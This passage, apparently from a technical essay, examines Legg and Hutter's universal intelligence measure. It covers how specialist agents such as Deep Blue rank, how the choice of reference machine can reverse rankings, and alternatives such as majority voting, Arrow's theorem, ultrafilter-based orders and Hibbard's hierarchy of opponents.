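The general agent's score is almost six times the specialist's 0.033. Perfect chess adds less than a millionth to the specialist's total, nearly all of which comes from its poor results in the other three environments. If its value in chess fell to 0.1, it could make up the loss by improving from 0.1 to 0.100004 in the simplest environment.

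Twenty bits is a very low estimate of the complexity of chess, since it is less than three characters of ordinary text. A program containing the rules and an opponent would be much longer, so chess would have a much smaller weight. In this example, the specialist would come out ahead only if chess had a complexity of 2 bits or less.

Legg thought the AI of 2008 resembled the specialist, because its systems were powerful in some domain but not adaptable enough to be truly intelligent. Early AI researchers had worked on simple reasoning and pattern matching, which were general but hard to extend. The field had then turned to increasingly narrow problems, and Legg wrote that it had "gone backwards" as measured by universal intelligence. The models of 2026 are harder to describe as narrow. *From AGI to ASI* lists achievements that range from mathematical proofs to translating a 500,000-line program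 into another language.

The low rank of specialists was deliberate. *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, a magazine article by Fievet (2005), quotes Hutter and Legg as saying that Deep Blue would score very low, and that this fitted their view of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt. The comparison with the program that predicts only 0000… and 1111… came later, in Legg's thesis, and is much harder to accept.

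### Does Deep Blue's low rank show a fault in the weights?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think the weights are the problem. In their illustration, the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less have about 95% of the weight, and all the others, "where more interesting things might happen", share 5%. The exact figures depend on the reference machine, but on any machine a finite number of environments has nearly all the weight. Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same point with a threshold of 100 bits. Almost all environments are more complex than that, but they have very little effect on agents' scores.

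A genius who was not very good at simple things would therefore score badly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubt that an agent solving every problem below 20 bits and none above must be more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all levels. They sketch four imaginary agents whose results vary with the complexity of the environment. One of them ranks second when simple environments dominate, but last when only the most complex ones count.

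Hibbard likewise objects that easy environments count for more than difficult ones, which is not how we judge people. A chess player gets more credit for beating a grandmaster than for noticing that a sequence consists entirely of zeros. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) explores weights based on difficulty, measured by the complexity of an acceptable way of doing the task. Winning at chess requires a far more complex method than predicting endless zeros. Legg conceded that weights based on the simplest good solution might have some merit.

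The other reading is that the ranking is right about Deep Blue and our intuition is wrong. Legg points out that any person who can play chess could easily learn to predict a row of zeros. When we see good chess, we assume the player has simpler abilities too, but Deep Blue lacks them. IQ tests mislead us about programs for the same reason.

Legg adds that everyday usage is a poor guide to a technical term. Physicists don't change their definition of energy because people say they feel "full of energy". This is a fair defence of a definition that departs a little from ordinary speech. But Legg supports the measure partly by showing that it puts simple agents in a natural order, so an unnatural result must count somewhat against it.

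Some of the critics' own work supports Legg on chess. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that complex but specific tasks, such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, are unsuitable for evaluating machine intelligence or measuring progress in AI. In their 2010 paper, they add that complex environments contain many simple patterns. For example, an environment may behave in a complicated way only after one particular sequence of twenty choices between two buttons. A random player has about one chance in a million of producing that sequence, and otherwise sees only simple behaviour. An agent that can exploit simple patterns will therefore also earn some reward in many complex environments, while Deep Blue will not.

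Deep Blue does poorly under Hibbard's alternative too. He ranks agents by the hardest level they can pass, where each level is a set of opponents whose next symbol the agent must learn to predict. In one version, the first level has four opponents: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the agent's last guess, and one plays the opposite of that guess. Deep Blue would fail this level because it only plays chess. The constant-sequence program would also fail, because beating the fourth opponent requires alternating guesses, so both would be at level zero.

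They also tie in Alexander and Hutter's version, both scoring 0, as long as the constant-sequence program learns only from the symbols it observes and ignores its rewards. Two reasonable changes to the measure thus remove the odd ranking, though neither ranks Deep Blue above the constant-sequence program.

The case for ranking general learners above Deep Blue is much stronger. The general agent's lead in the toy example doesn't depend on the simplicity weights, although they make it much larger. With equal weights on the four environments, the general agent still scores 0.40 to the specialist's 0.325. If the three environments other than chess share their weight equally, the specialist wins only when chess has more than about 31% of the total. Under most weightings, an agent that does fairly well in many environments beats one that excels in a single environment.

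Deep Blue and the constant-sequence program are both specialists. Each succeeds where the other fails, so their order depends almost entirely on the weight of chess relative to two trivial sequences. The critics are right that this is a poor basis for calling one of them more intelligent, but it is still reasonable to place both far below an agent that can learn.

### Where a human would rank

Legg was much less sure where a human would rank. He expected a person in a simple environment to find the structure and use it to get reward. People can notice that a lamp's colour shows which button to press, that alternating earns reward, or that a climb is worth the effort. He thought it was hard to know how well a person would do in more complex environments.

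His reason was that much of the human brain is specialised for processing particular kinds of sensory information. Most people can recognise a friend in a photograph at a glance, but few could from a printed list of every pixel's brightness. The two contain the same information, and a program might handle either equally well. There is no special reason for the patterns in the sum's environments to suit human eyes and ears, so by this standard people are quite specialised too.

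*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) ends its discussion of humans by saying that experiments are needed. The longer 2007 paper and Legg's thesis also suggest, in the form of a question, that a human's universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

If simple environments carry nearly all the weight, any person or algorithm that masters them already has most of the available score. Science, language and long-term planning could add only a little, because the environments that require them are complex. A human could therefore be far more capable than a learning algorithm in ordinary life but score only slightly higher on this scale, or even lower if the algorithm learned simple patterns faster. Legg had no measurements to settle the matter in 2008, and experiments that compared people with learning programs came only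 later.

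## Checking whether the ranking depends on the reference machine

Every ranking done by hand took the lengths of the environments' programs as given. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter did not say which language to use. If another reasonable language puts the agents in a different order, the ranking reflects the choice of language as much as the agents.

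### Why a fixed constant can reverse a ranking

The invariance theorem limits how far the choice of machine can change complexity. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Each machine needs a translator program to run the other's programs. The constant is the length of the longer translator, so it depends on the two machines but not on x.

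The constant c hardly matters for long strings. If c is 1,000 bits, changing the reference machine changes the complexity of ten million random bits by at most 0.01%. The change also has a limited effect on prediction. A universal predictor's number of mistakes on a program-generated sequence is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Leike and Hutter point out that a different machine therefore changes this limit only by a constant, however long the sequence is.

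Agents' scores are more sensitive to the choice of reference machine, because an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity. A change of c bits in complexity can multiply or divide the weight by 2^c, which is about a thousand for 10 bits.

The toy ranking with four environments shows the effect. We can build a second machine from the first. If a program starts with 1, the new machine runs chess. If it starts with 0, the new machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as the first machine would. The new machine is still universal, since every program for the first machine works on it with one extra bit, a 0 at the start.

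| Environment | Bits on first machine | Bits on second machine | Weight on second machine | General agent's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Next simplest | 4 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| More complex | 6 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Total, first machine** | | | | **0.188** | **0.033** |
| **Total, second machine** | | | | **0.144** | **0.516** |

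The general agent led by almost six to one before, and now the specialist leads by more than three to one. The agents are the same, and no complexity has changed by more than 19 bits.

The theorem guarantees that a large enough lead survives a change of reference machine. If no weight can rise or fall by more than a factor of 2^c, no agent's total can either, so an agent that leads by a factor of more than 4^c stays ahead on the other machine. The lead must exceed a factor of 4 when c = 1, and a factor of about a million when c = 10. A translator between two ordinary programming languages can easily take thousands of bits, so the theorem alone guarantees hardly any ranking that people care about.

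The same factor appears in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which concerns predictors trained to imitate the universal mixture of one machine. If such a predictor is within an error η of that mixture, its average-case guarantee also holds for another machine's mixture, with an extra error of the order of c + 4^c·η that does not depend on how far ahead the predictor has to go. A developer can reduce η by training the predictor better, but a ranking of agents has no such error to reduce.

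### Hibbard's biased machine

Legg and Hutter warned that changing the reference machine could change agents' relative scores. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) gives an extreme example. Its machine runs one chosen environment when given the one-bit program 1. Programs for all other environments must begin with a long row of zeros, say eleven. The chosen environment then has a weight of ½ and all the others together have a weight of less than 0.001, so an agent's score is half its value in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001.

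If the reference machine gives most of the weight to chess, the scale mostly measures skill at chess. The machine can also give most of the weight to an environment that doesn't test any recognisable ability. Hibbard describes one built from a table of AIXI's possible moves in the first n rounds. It gives AIXI no reward in those rounds and gives some other agent full reward. If this environment has most of the weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI, which has the highest possible score only on the machine used to define it.

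One way to avoid such favourites is to stop giving short programs more weight. Hibbard tried this in a finite version of the measure. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits, which would make it a finite-state machine. Such a machine is a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each state and action. The tester sets a lower and upper limit on the number of states, which leaves finitely many tables. All tables of the same size can then have equal weight, and larger ones can count for more.

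Hibbard then adds the condition that an environment never returns to an earlier state, and proves that every agent gets the same score. Suppose one table gives a reward of 1 for pressing red in state 7, and another is identical except that this reward is 0. The agent cannot have visited state 7 before, so it arrives in the same way in both tables and is equally likely to press red. Its reward for that press therefore averages ½ across the two tables. The same pairing works for every state and action, so if all rewards are 0 or 1, AIXI, Deep Blue and the random agent all score ½.

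Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets this condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents an exact return to an earlier state. People still learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones. When environments are weighted equally, this resemblance no longer helps, because what happened in one state is no guide to what will happen in the next. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to give more weight to environments where agents can predict the future from the past.

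He therefore goes back to program length, but would write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. He would also set a minimum program length, which rules out his own one-bit trick. This is a sensible way to design a test, but the tester must still choose the language, and two careful testers could choose differently.

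### How any behaviour can become the best

AIXI also needs a reference machine, which sets its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. A predictor with strange initial beliefs recovers, because it sees the right answer after every guess. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action it avoids can last forever. Leike and Hutter use this to make AIXI follow almost any policy (a complete rule for choosing actions).

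The construction starts with any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. Next comes an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture until the agent first departs from the policy. After that, the agent never receives any reward. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It is a legitimate universal prior because every computable environment still has some weight.

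With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 that departing from the policy leads to hell. Nothing AIXI sees while following the policy can change those odds, because its observations would be the same in either case. Departing is therefore worth at most 1/101, even if it would earn the maximum reward in the ordinary mixture, so AIXI follows the policy as long as its expected reward is above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior the dogmatic prior. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same and score lower than an agent that flips a coin.

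If agents care only about a fixed number of rounds, then for every policy there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal one. If they care about all future rounds, with discounting, then for every computable policy there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, so even an agent that does nothing can be rated almost maximally intelligent. Conversely, AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

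Rigging the measure against an ordinary AIXI is even easier. The tester finds out AIXI's first action and defines an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which all agents tie, provided the agents have two buttons, red and blue, and care about only a fixed number of rounds, say 50. Every program starts with 50 bits, and a 1 in place k swaps the buttons in round k. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so red is exactly as good as blue in every round. Hibbard had thought it would be interesting to find a universal machine on which all agents score almost the same. The obstacle he saw was that the score counts each environment once,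 however many programs produce it. Leike and Hutter's version avoids this by summing over programs instead of environments.

They regard all these machines as unnatural, but Legg and Hutter's definition does not exclude them. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls the resulting measure "entirely subjective". "Relative" would be a better word, because once someone chooses the reference machine, the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

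### Memorised moves and dense scores

Even with the reference machine fixed, an agent can score well by memorising AIXI's first moves. If two policies agree for the first k rounds, their scores can differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after round k. A table of AIXI's moves was impossibly large when rewards shrank by only 5% per round. If each reward instead counts half as much as the one before, seven rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. With ten possible observations per round, the table then needs only about a million rows. It would fit on a phone, although nobody knows how to fill it in.

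The same method works for copying any policy, so the scores of computable policies are dense among the scores of all policies, which means that programs can score arbitrarily close to any policy's score. This includes AIXI's score, even though no program can be AIXI.

Density does not mean that every number between the lowest and highest score belongs to some agent. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where one first action leads to maximum reward forever and the other to none. Every agent that does not choose at random scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 on that machine, so the first action almost completely determines the ranking.

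### Looking for a natural machine

Legg suggested allowing only simple machines, for example by limiting how many internal states and symbols they have. He expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on highly intelligent agents. He also thought the order of his simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

This is believable for agents that are far apart. The toy specialist wins only if chess takes 2 bits or fewer, which would require a machine designed for chess. For the same reason, Deep Blue will almost certainly stay below the program that predicts constant sequences, so choosing a simple machine doesn't remove that odd result. The order is less certain for agents that are close together. In the coin games, a difference of just over two bits decided the order, and two equally simple machines could easily differ by that much.

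Leike and Hutter consider accepting a machine only if there are short translators between it and a standard machine, in both directions. Their own results show that this rule is weak, because it can accept the dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, that machine needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but this description can be short if the policy is to do nothing. The rule also requires that we already have a standard machine.

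Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to find natural machines without assuming a standard. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He imagines a string of a million coin flips. An ordinary machine running a random program has a chance of about 2^(−1,000,000) of printing it. A contrived machine has a chance of at least ½, because it prints the string whenever the first bit is 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and works like the ordinary machine. The contrived machine can therefore imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one.

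He turned the idea into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one random bit, the way it handles the rest of its input defines a machine, often a different one. The walk moves between machines in this way, staying among the universal ones. If it spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. Averaging a string's complexity over the machines, weighted by those shares, would then give a complexity that did not depend on any single machine.

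The long-run shares do not exist, because the walk can keep moving to new machines forever without returning. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which machine number i leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that enters at the start follows the whole chain with probability ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29.

Müller thinks all similar attempts must fail. If we relabel every machine's outputs in the same way, for example by swapping 0s and 1s, the machines imitate one another exactly as easily as before, so a test based on imitation gives no reason to prefer one labelling. Some sets of relabellings can turn any string into infinitely many others. These would all need the same probability, which would have to be zero. The walk settles for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

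This is a strong argument against any method that treats all labellings alike. Counting states and symbols avoids it by adopting a convention for describing machines. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that a convention is necessary and proposes that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because it stands out. People could still write programs in the languages they prefer, but they would have to supply an interpreter and count it as added information. Someone who wanted chess to take 1 bit would have to list a chess program among the assumptions. This makes a bias visible, although people still have to agree on the minimal machine.

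### Letting agents learn the bias

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested to Legg that agents could carry what they learn from one test environment to the next. An intelligent agent would then adapt to the reference machine. On the chess-first machine, for example, the general agent would face chess repeatedly and could practise. It would overtake the specialist once its value in chess rose from 0.1 to about 0.85. Deep Blue would gain nothing from repeated encounters with simple sequences, because it doesn't learn.

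This makes the test fairer to agents that learn, but chess still has most of the weight, so the test now favours the agents that learn chess best. It also creates a new way to cheat. Legg notes that if a test runs environment programs from shortest to longest, the tester has to reset the agent between them, or the agent could learn the order of the test.

Dayan's suggestion also would not help an agent that is too afraid to explore. Leike shows that another kind of agent, which uses Thompson sampling, can overcome its initial beliefs. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Leike proves that its value converges to that of the best policy.

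Such a guarantee does not depend on the reference machine, but it is a poor basis for a ranking because it doesn't measure how quickly an agent improves. Leike and Hutter also point out that an agent can meet one standard of this kind by walking into a trap. If rewards in the trap are low whatever the agent does and the best policy there is simple, the agent will soon be doing as well as possible.

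### Requiring symmetry

Alexander and Hutter would accept only symmetric machines, on which each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. With a suitable encoding, adding one bit to the front of each program makes a machine symmetric. The bit determines whether the machine reverses the signs of the rewards.

Symmetry rules out Leike and Hutter's most embarrassing result, in which an agent that does nothing comes first. Such an agent ignores its rewards, so it scores exactly 0 on every symmetric machine and cannot come first if any agent scores above 0. A similar change makes a machine treat all actions alike. In the two-button example, always pressing red scored 0.141 and always pressing blue scored 0.078, but they would tie on such a machine.

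Making the machine symmetric removes only the biases that help agents succeed without using their rewards as a guide. If we make the chess-first machine symmetric, chess and its mirror image, in which losing is rewarded, take 2 bits each, so together they still have a weight of ½. Deep Blue's score falls to 0, but a specialist that could tell from its rewards whether to win or lose would keep the chess specialist's earlier advantage.

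Negative scores also make it less clear how to order agents. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test evidently knows the answers, so Alexander and Hutter consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure. That measure would rank an agent at −0.3 above one at 0.1. They also describe a symmetric machine for which no program can always tell whether an agent's score is above or below zero.

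### Stating the machine along with the score

Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually avoid the problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this practice and applies the same standard to its own theory's predictions. This standard is too strict for ranking agents. Suppose two agents act differently in some situation that both can reach. One environment can lead them there and reward only the first agent's action, while another rewards only the second's. Hibbard's construction can produce a machine that gives either environment most of the weight. Each agent therefore ranks higher on some machine, so no ranking of the two holds on every machine.

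The alternative is to accept that a score is relative to a machine. Alexander and Hutter see this as a possible advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program would give a measure of chess intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which deals with agents that learn alongside other agents, simply assumes a canonical machine. *From AGI to ASI* argues that the universal prior follows from first principles and so is not arbitrary. That is a fair defence of giving simpler environments more weight, but those principles do not determine which machine to use.

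A relative score can still be useful if the tester chooses the machine in advance, whether it is a small Turing machine, a programming language or even a language model. The rigged machines were all built using knowledge of the agents or the task. Hibbard's construction requires a favourite environment, and Leike and Hutter's constructions require a policy to protect or AIXI's first action. A tester who publishes the machine before seeing the agents can't tailor it to them.

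The choice of reference machine could still be unlucky, so the tester should try several plausible machines and rank only the pairs whose order stays the same. The toy general agent would probably stay ahead of the chess specialist. The order of the agent that always guesses one head and the agent that repeats the last result might well change, and the tester would then have to leave them unranked.

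## Comparing two agents without scoring either

The reference machine matters because universal intelligence is a weighted sum of an agent's results across environments, and the machine sets the weights. A tester who only wants to know which of two agents is more intelligent could try to skip the sum and compare their results one environment at a time.

### Dominance settles very few pairs

Dominance, which requires one agent to do at least as well as the other in every environment, needs no weights but rarely ranks one agent above the other. Suppose two agents are equally likely to win in each environment, independently of the other environments, and never tie. With three environments, one agent dominates the other a quarter of the time. With ten, this happens in one of every 512 pairs.

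Hutter proved that no agent dominates AIXI, and he regarded this as a condition that any optimal agent must meet. Leike and Hutter later proved that no agent dominates any other, which took away most of the earlier result's value. Restricting the test to simpler environments doesn't help much because, as they note, their proof needs only environments with finitely many internal states.

Hutter also saw why a tester might want a less cautious rule than dominance. A large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few, but under dominance an agent that does worse in even one environment can't rank above the other.

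### Majority votes can go in a circle

Majority voting does allow it. An agent gets one vote for each environment where it earns more than the other agent, and the agent with more votes ranks higher. Here are three agents in three environments.

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |

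A beats B in environments 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3. Each contest ends 2–1, and the results form a cycle. Adding up each agent's scores gives a three-way tie at 6. Unequal weights would break the tie but could never produce a cycle, because the totals are numbers, which cannot be ranked in a cycle.

The Borda count avoids circles by giving an agent one point for every rival it beats in each environment, but adding a third agent can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose A beats B in three environments out of five, so it leads 3–2. Then C is added, and it comes last in the three environments that A won and between B and A in the other two. B now has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2, although C did not win any environment.

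The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that some such fault is unavoidable. Suppose a voting rule always turns the rankings of finitely many voters into one consistent ranking of three or more candidates, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two candidates based only on how voters rank those two. Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem applies to AI benchmarks too, with tasks as the voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites Zhang and Hardt, who use the theorem to show a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking. *Beyond Arrow* looks for cases where the metrics are compatible. For each subject in MMLU, it checks whether the models can be placed along a single line so that each of three metrics from the HELM evaluation suite has one peak and ranks models lower the further they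 are from it on either side. If all three metrics fit, majority voting among them cannot produce a cycle. The agents in the table fail this check because the agent in the middle of such a line could never come last, and A, B and C each come last once.

### How an ultrafilter picks the winner

Arrow's theorem requires finitely many voters, but there are infinitely many environments. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* uses this difference. Its agents and environments are deterministic, and the environments form an infinite list. Each environment counts as a vote that the agent with the higher total reward in it is more intelligent, or that the two are equal if their rewards are equal.

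Counting votes no longer works, since both agents may have infinitely many. The tester instead needs a rule for which sets of environments are winning blocs, meaning sets that can decide the result by voting together. An ultrafilter is a collection of winning blocs that obeys four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- A winning bloc remains one if more environments join it.
- If the list is split into two parts, one part is a winning bloc.
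- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

An ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning bloc, which rules out a dictator. Alexander has good reason to want this, because for any agent and any one environment, another agent could earn just as much in that environment by replaying the same actions without looking at its observations.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) illustrates the last condition with a country where the Dog party wins one election and the Cat party wins the next. The condition implies that the people who switched from Dog to Cat could win a third election by themselves. Ordinary majorities don't work like this, which is how the circle arose. Environments 1 and 3 put A above B, and environments 1 and 2 put B above C. The two majorities share only environment 1, which the other two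 can outvote.

These conditions are enough to rank every pair. For any two agents A and B, the list splits into the environments where A earns more, those where B earns more and those where they tie. No two of these parts can both be winning blocs, because they share no environments and the empty set would then be a winning bloc too. If neither of the first two parts is a winning bloc, then the complement of each is. These complements share only the ties, so the ties form a winning bloc and the agents rank equal.

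The order also cannot be circular. Suppose A earns more than B throughout one winning bloc, and B earns more than C throughout another. The environments common to both blocs also form a winning bloc, and A earns more than C in all of them, so A ranks above C.

Arrow's theorem looks almost obvious in these terms. With finitely many voters, we can split them into two groups, keep the winning one, and repeat until one voter remains, who is the dictator. With infinitely many, the splitting may never reach a single voter. The economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann proved in 1972 that under any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, the winning groups form an ultrafilter, and that the rule is a dictatorship only if the ultrafilter is not free.

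Other rules for comparing agents may still exist, because Arrow's framework allows any combination of votes, whereas an environment's votes on different pairs of agents are linked. Alexander expects this difference to be hard to exploit.

Universal intelligence avoids Arrow's theorem differently, by using how much reward each agent earns as well as which agent earns more. Alexander ignores the margin, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. He defends this on the grounds that every environment has equivalents that differ only in the scale of their rewards. That argument is less persuasive against Legg and Hutter, because they limit total reward to 1, so an environment's rewards can't be scaled up indefinitely.

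### Teams and quitters

Alexander accepts such an abstract order because he can prove things about it. Some of his theorems concern teams. A simple team acts as its first member would if the opening observation is an even number, and as its second member would if it is odd. He proves that if both members of one team rank above their counterparts in another, the first team ranks above the second.

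Average reward does not guarantee this. In the following example, half the environments open with an even number. A and B each average 0.65 and their counterparts average 0.5, yet the team of A and B does worse in every environment.

| Agent | Even opening | Odd opening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Each counterpart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
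| Team of counterparts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A more flexible team waits until its members would act differently, then uses what it has seen to decide which one to follow. Alexander proves that such a team always ties with one of its members. This elegant result is a serious weakness in a measure of general intelligence. Suppose one specialist earns full reward after even openings and nothing after odd ones, and another does the reverse. Their team earns full reward everywhere, yet it ranks no higher than the higher-ranked specialist. The order gives no credit for breadth, which Legg and Hutter's definition was meant to reward. Alexander himself calls his comparators "rather monolithic".

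He also studies agents that stop playing once they have collected a certain total reward. Stopping early cannot raise an agent's rank if environments never give negative rewards, but it might if they can, because the agent avoids later losses. Whether the cautious agent is more intelligent then depends on how much risk we think an agent should take, which the choice of ultrafilter settles implicitly.

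### The cost of using an ultrafilter

Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and also that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander accepts that his comparators are useless for concrete computations.

Different ultrafilters can give different orders. Suppose the three environments in the voting table repeat forever, so that environments 4, 7, 10 and so on give the same scores as environment 1. This splits the list into three groups, and any ultrafilter makes exactly one of them a winning bloc. If it is the first group, the order is A, B, C. The second gives B, C, A, and the third gives C, A, B. None of these orders is circular, but each lets a third of the environments outvote the rest, and nothing about the agents determines which third.

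With a free ultrafilter, any finite part of the list also has no effect on the order. If a finite part could decide the order, splitting it repeatedly would leave a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. Results in the first million environments therefore don't matter, and no finite set of test results could show which of two agents ranks higher. If Alexander's list contains each environment once, his order disregards all environments of up to 100 bits, since there are finitely many of them. That is at least as hard to defend as universal intelligence's heavy reliance on those environments, which he criticises.

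He sees the variety of orders as a merit, since different ultrafilters might capture different kinds of intelligence. A list of chess games, for example, orders agents by chess skill. But nobody can publish a free ultrafilter, whereas a tester can publish a reference machine before testing begins.

### A ladder of opponents

Hibbard's hierarchy ranks agents by the hardest level of opponents they can learn to predict. It also avoids weights, and a tester can write it down. In every round, the agent and its opponent choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the agent wins if the digits match. The agent passes an opponent if it wins every round from some point on, with no limit on how long it takes to learn.

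In the finite version, level *m* contains all opponents with at most *m* internal states. An opponent is a table that gives its next state and next digit for each state and each guess the agent can make. There are four tables with one state, 256 with two and about 10²⁶ with ten.

Hibbard proves that for any given level, some agent can pass it. His agent simulates every opponent in the level and crosses off those whose moves don't match the ones played so far. In each round it predicts the move of the first opponent left on its list. Any opponent listed before the real one is either crossed off at some point or keeps making the same moves as the real one, so the agent eventually stops making mistakes. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needs fewer rounds ranks higher.

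The ladder is strict, because an agent that loses to any of the four simplest opponents stays at level zero even if it beats every other opponent. The ladder also partly measures computing power, because an opponent with enough states can simulate the agent and choose the other digit. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard calls the game a computational resources arms race and reports software experiments suggesting that it is one for modest programs too.

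A second version limits the opponents' computing time instead of their states. Hibbard suggests allowing one step per move at level 1, two at level 2, and so on up to 100 at level 100. The next hundred levels would allow *n* steps on move *n*, then 2*n*, then 3*n* and so on. The difference between two level numbers is therefore a poor measure of how far apart the levels are. Level 100 gives opponents only one more step per move than level 99, while level 101 lets their computing time per move grow without limit as the game continues.

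Alexander and Hibbard keep the underlying idea, which is to measure an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it can beat grow, and look for better labels. Alexander and Hibbard consider the classes that computer scientists use for running times, such as "no faster than *n*²". These are familiar and precise, but they are categories, and one agent can belong to many of them. Another option is the ordinals, which continue counting after all the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω. In one standard scheme, the labels match running times like this:

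| Steps on move *n* | Ordinal label |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| *n* | ω |
| 2*n* | ω·2 |
| *n*² | ω² |
| *n*ⁿ | ω^ω |

Even finer labels exist, but they bring back the free ultrafilter.

Comparing two agents directly can be uncomputable, just as scoring them is. Alexander and Hibbard prove that, in the version with time limits, no program can always tell which of two agents ranks higher. They start with an agent that always guesses 1, which has a finite rank because it never beats an opponent that always plays 0. They take any program and build a second agent, which guesses 1 until that program stops running and then plays like some higher-ranked agent. The second agent ranks above the first only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether it will. The finite version avoids this problem because a game between two machines with finitely many states must eventually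 repeat itself.

### Whether there are enough real numbers

Growth rates also raise a doubt about numerical scores in general. The function 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every function in the endless series *n*, *n*², *n*³ and so on. Suppose that for each function in the series there is an agent that can beat all opponents up to that running time, and that one more agent can beat all opponents up to running time 2ⁿ. If each step up the series is worth at least one point, the scores rise past every whole number. The 2ⁿ agent would need a score higher than all of them, and no real number is that large.

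Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, extends this argument to anything that has an endless series of significant steps and something above them all. He finds it plausible that machine intelligence is like this, but presents it as speculation. He also offers it as a reply to Legg and Hutter, who invited critics to say concretely what was wrong with a numerical measure.

Despite the argument, a score can still put the agents in the right order. The agents in the series could score ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and the last agent 1. Any total order of agents that are computer programs fits into the real numbers, because all programs can be put in a list and Georg Cantor proved that any total order of the items on a list fits. But the spacing would be wrong, because the gaps shrink towards zero even though every step is significant. Alexander notes that small measurement errors would eventually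 swamp these gaps. In Stevens's terms, the scores would work as an ordinal scale but not as an interval scale.

The same limit applies to rewards. Alexander imagines a red button that always pays 1 and a blue button that pays an infinite amount on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the tester replaces infinity with a million, the blue button pays more at first. But after press 1,048,576, the next million is another 1,048,576 presses away, so an agent maximising its reward would switch to red, which pays more over that many presses. Real-valued rewards can therefore misrepresent a goal in which one outcome is worth more than any amount of another.

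### When to prefer an order to a number

An evaluator with a finite set of tests doesn't need ultrafilters, but still has to choose between adding up scores and counting wins. Counting wins is safer when the tests have no common unit, because rescaling one test's scores can change which agent has the higher average but not which agent won each test. It also suits a choice between two agents. With three or more, the evaluator has to check for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

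A numerical score is better when the size of a failure matters. An agent that narrowly wins nine tests and fails the tenth disastrously has a 9–1 majority, but it would be the wrong choice for many uses. Scores are also more convenient for tracking progress, although the Archimedean argument is a reason not to treat equal gains in score as equal gains in intelligence.

Chess ratings are a compromise, because the Elo system calculates a number from wins, draws and losses alone. Alexander considers such ratings far more practical than his own ordering, though a player's rating depends partly on the sequence of their results.

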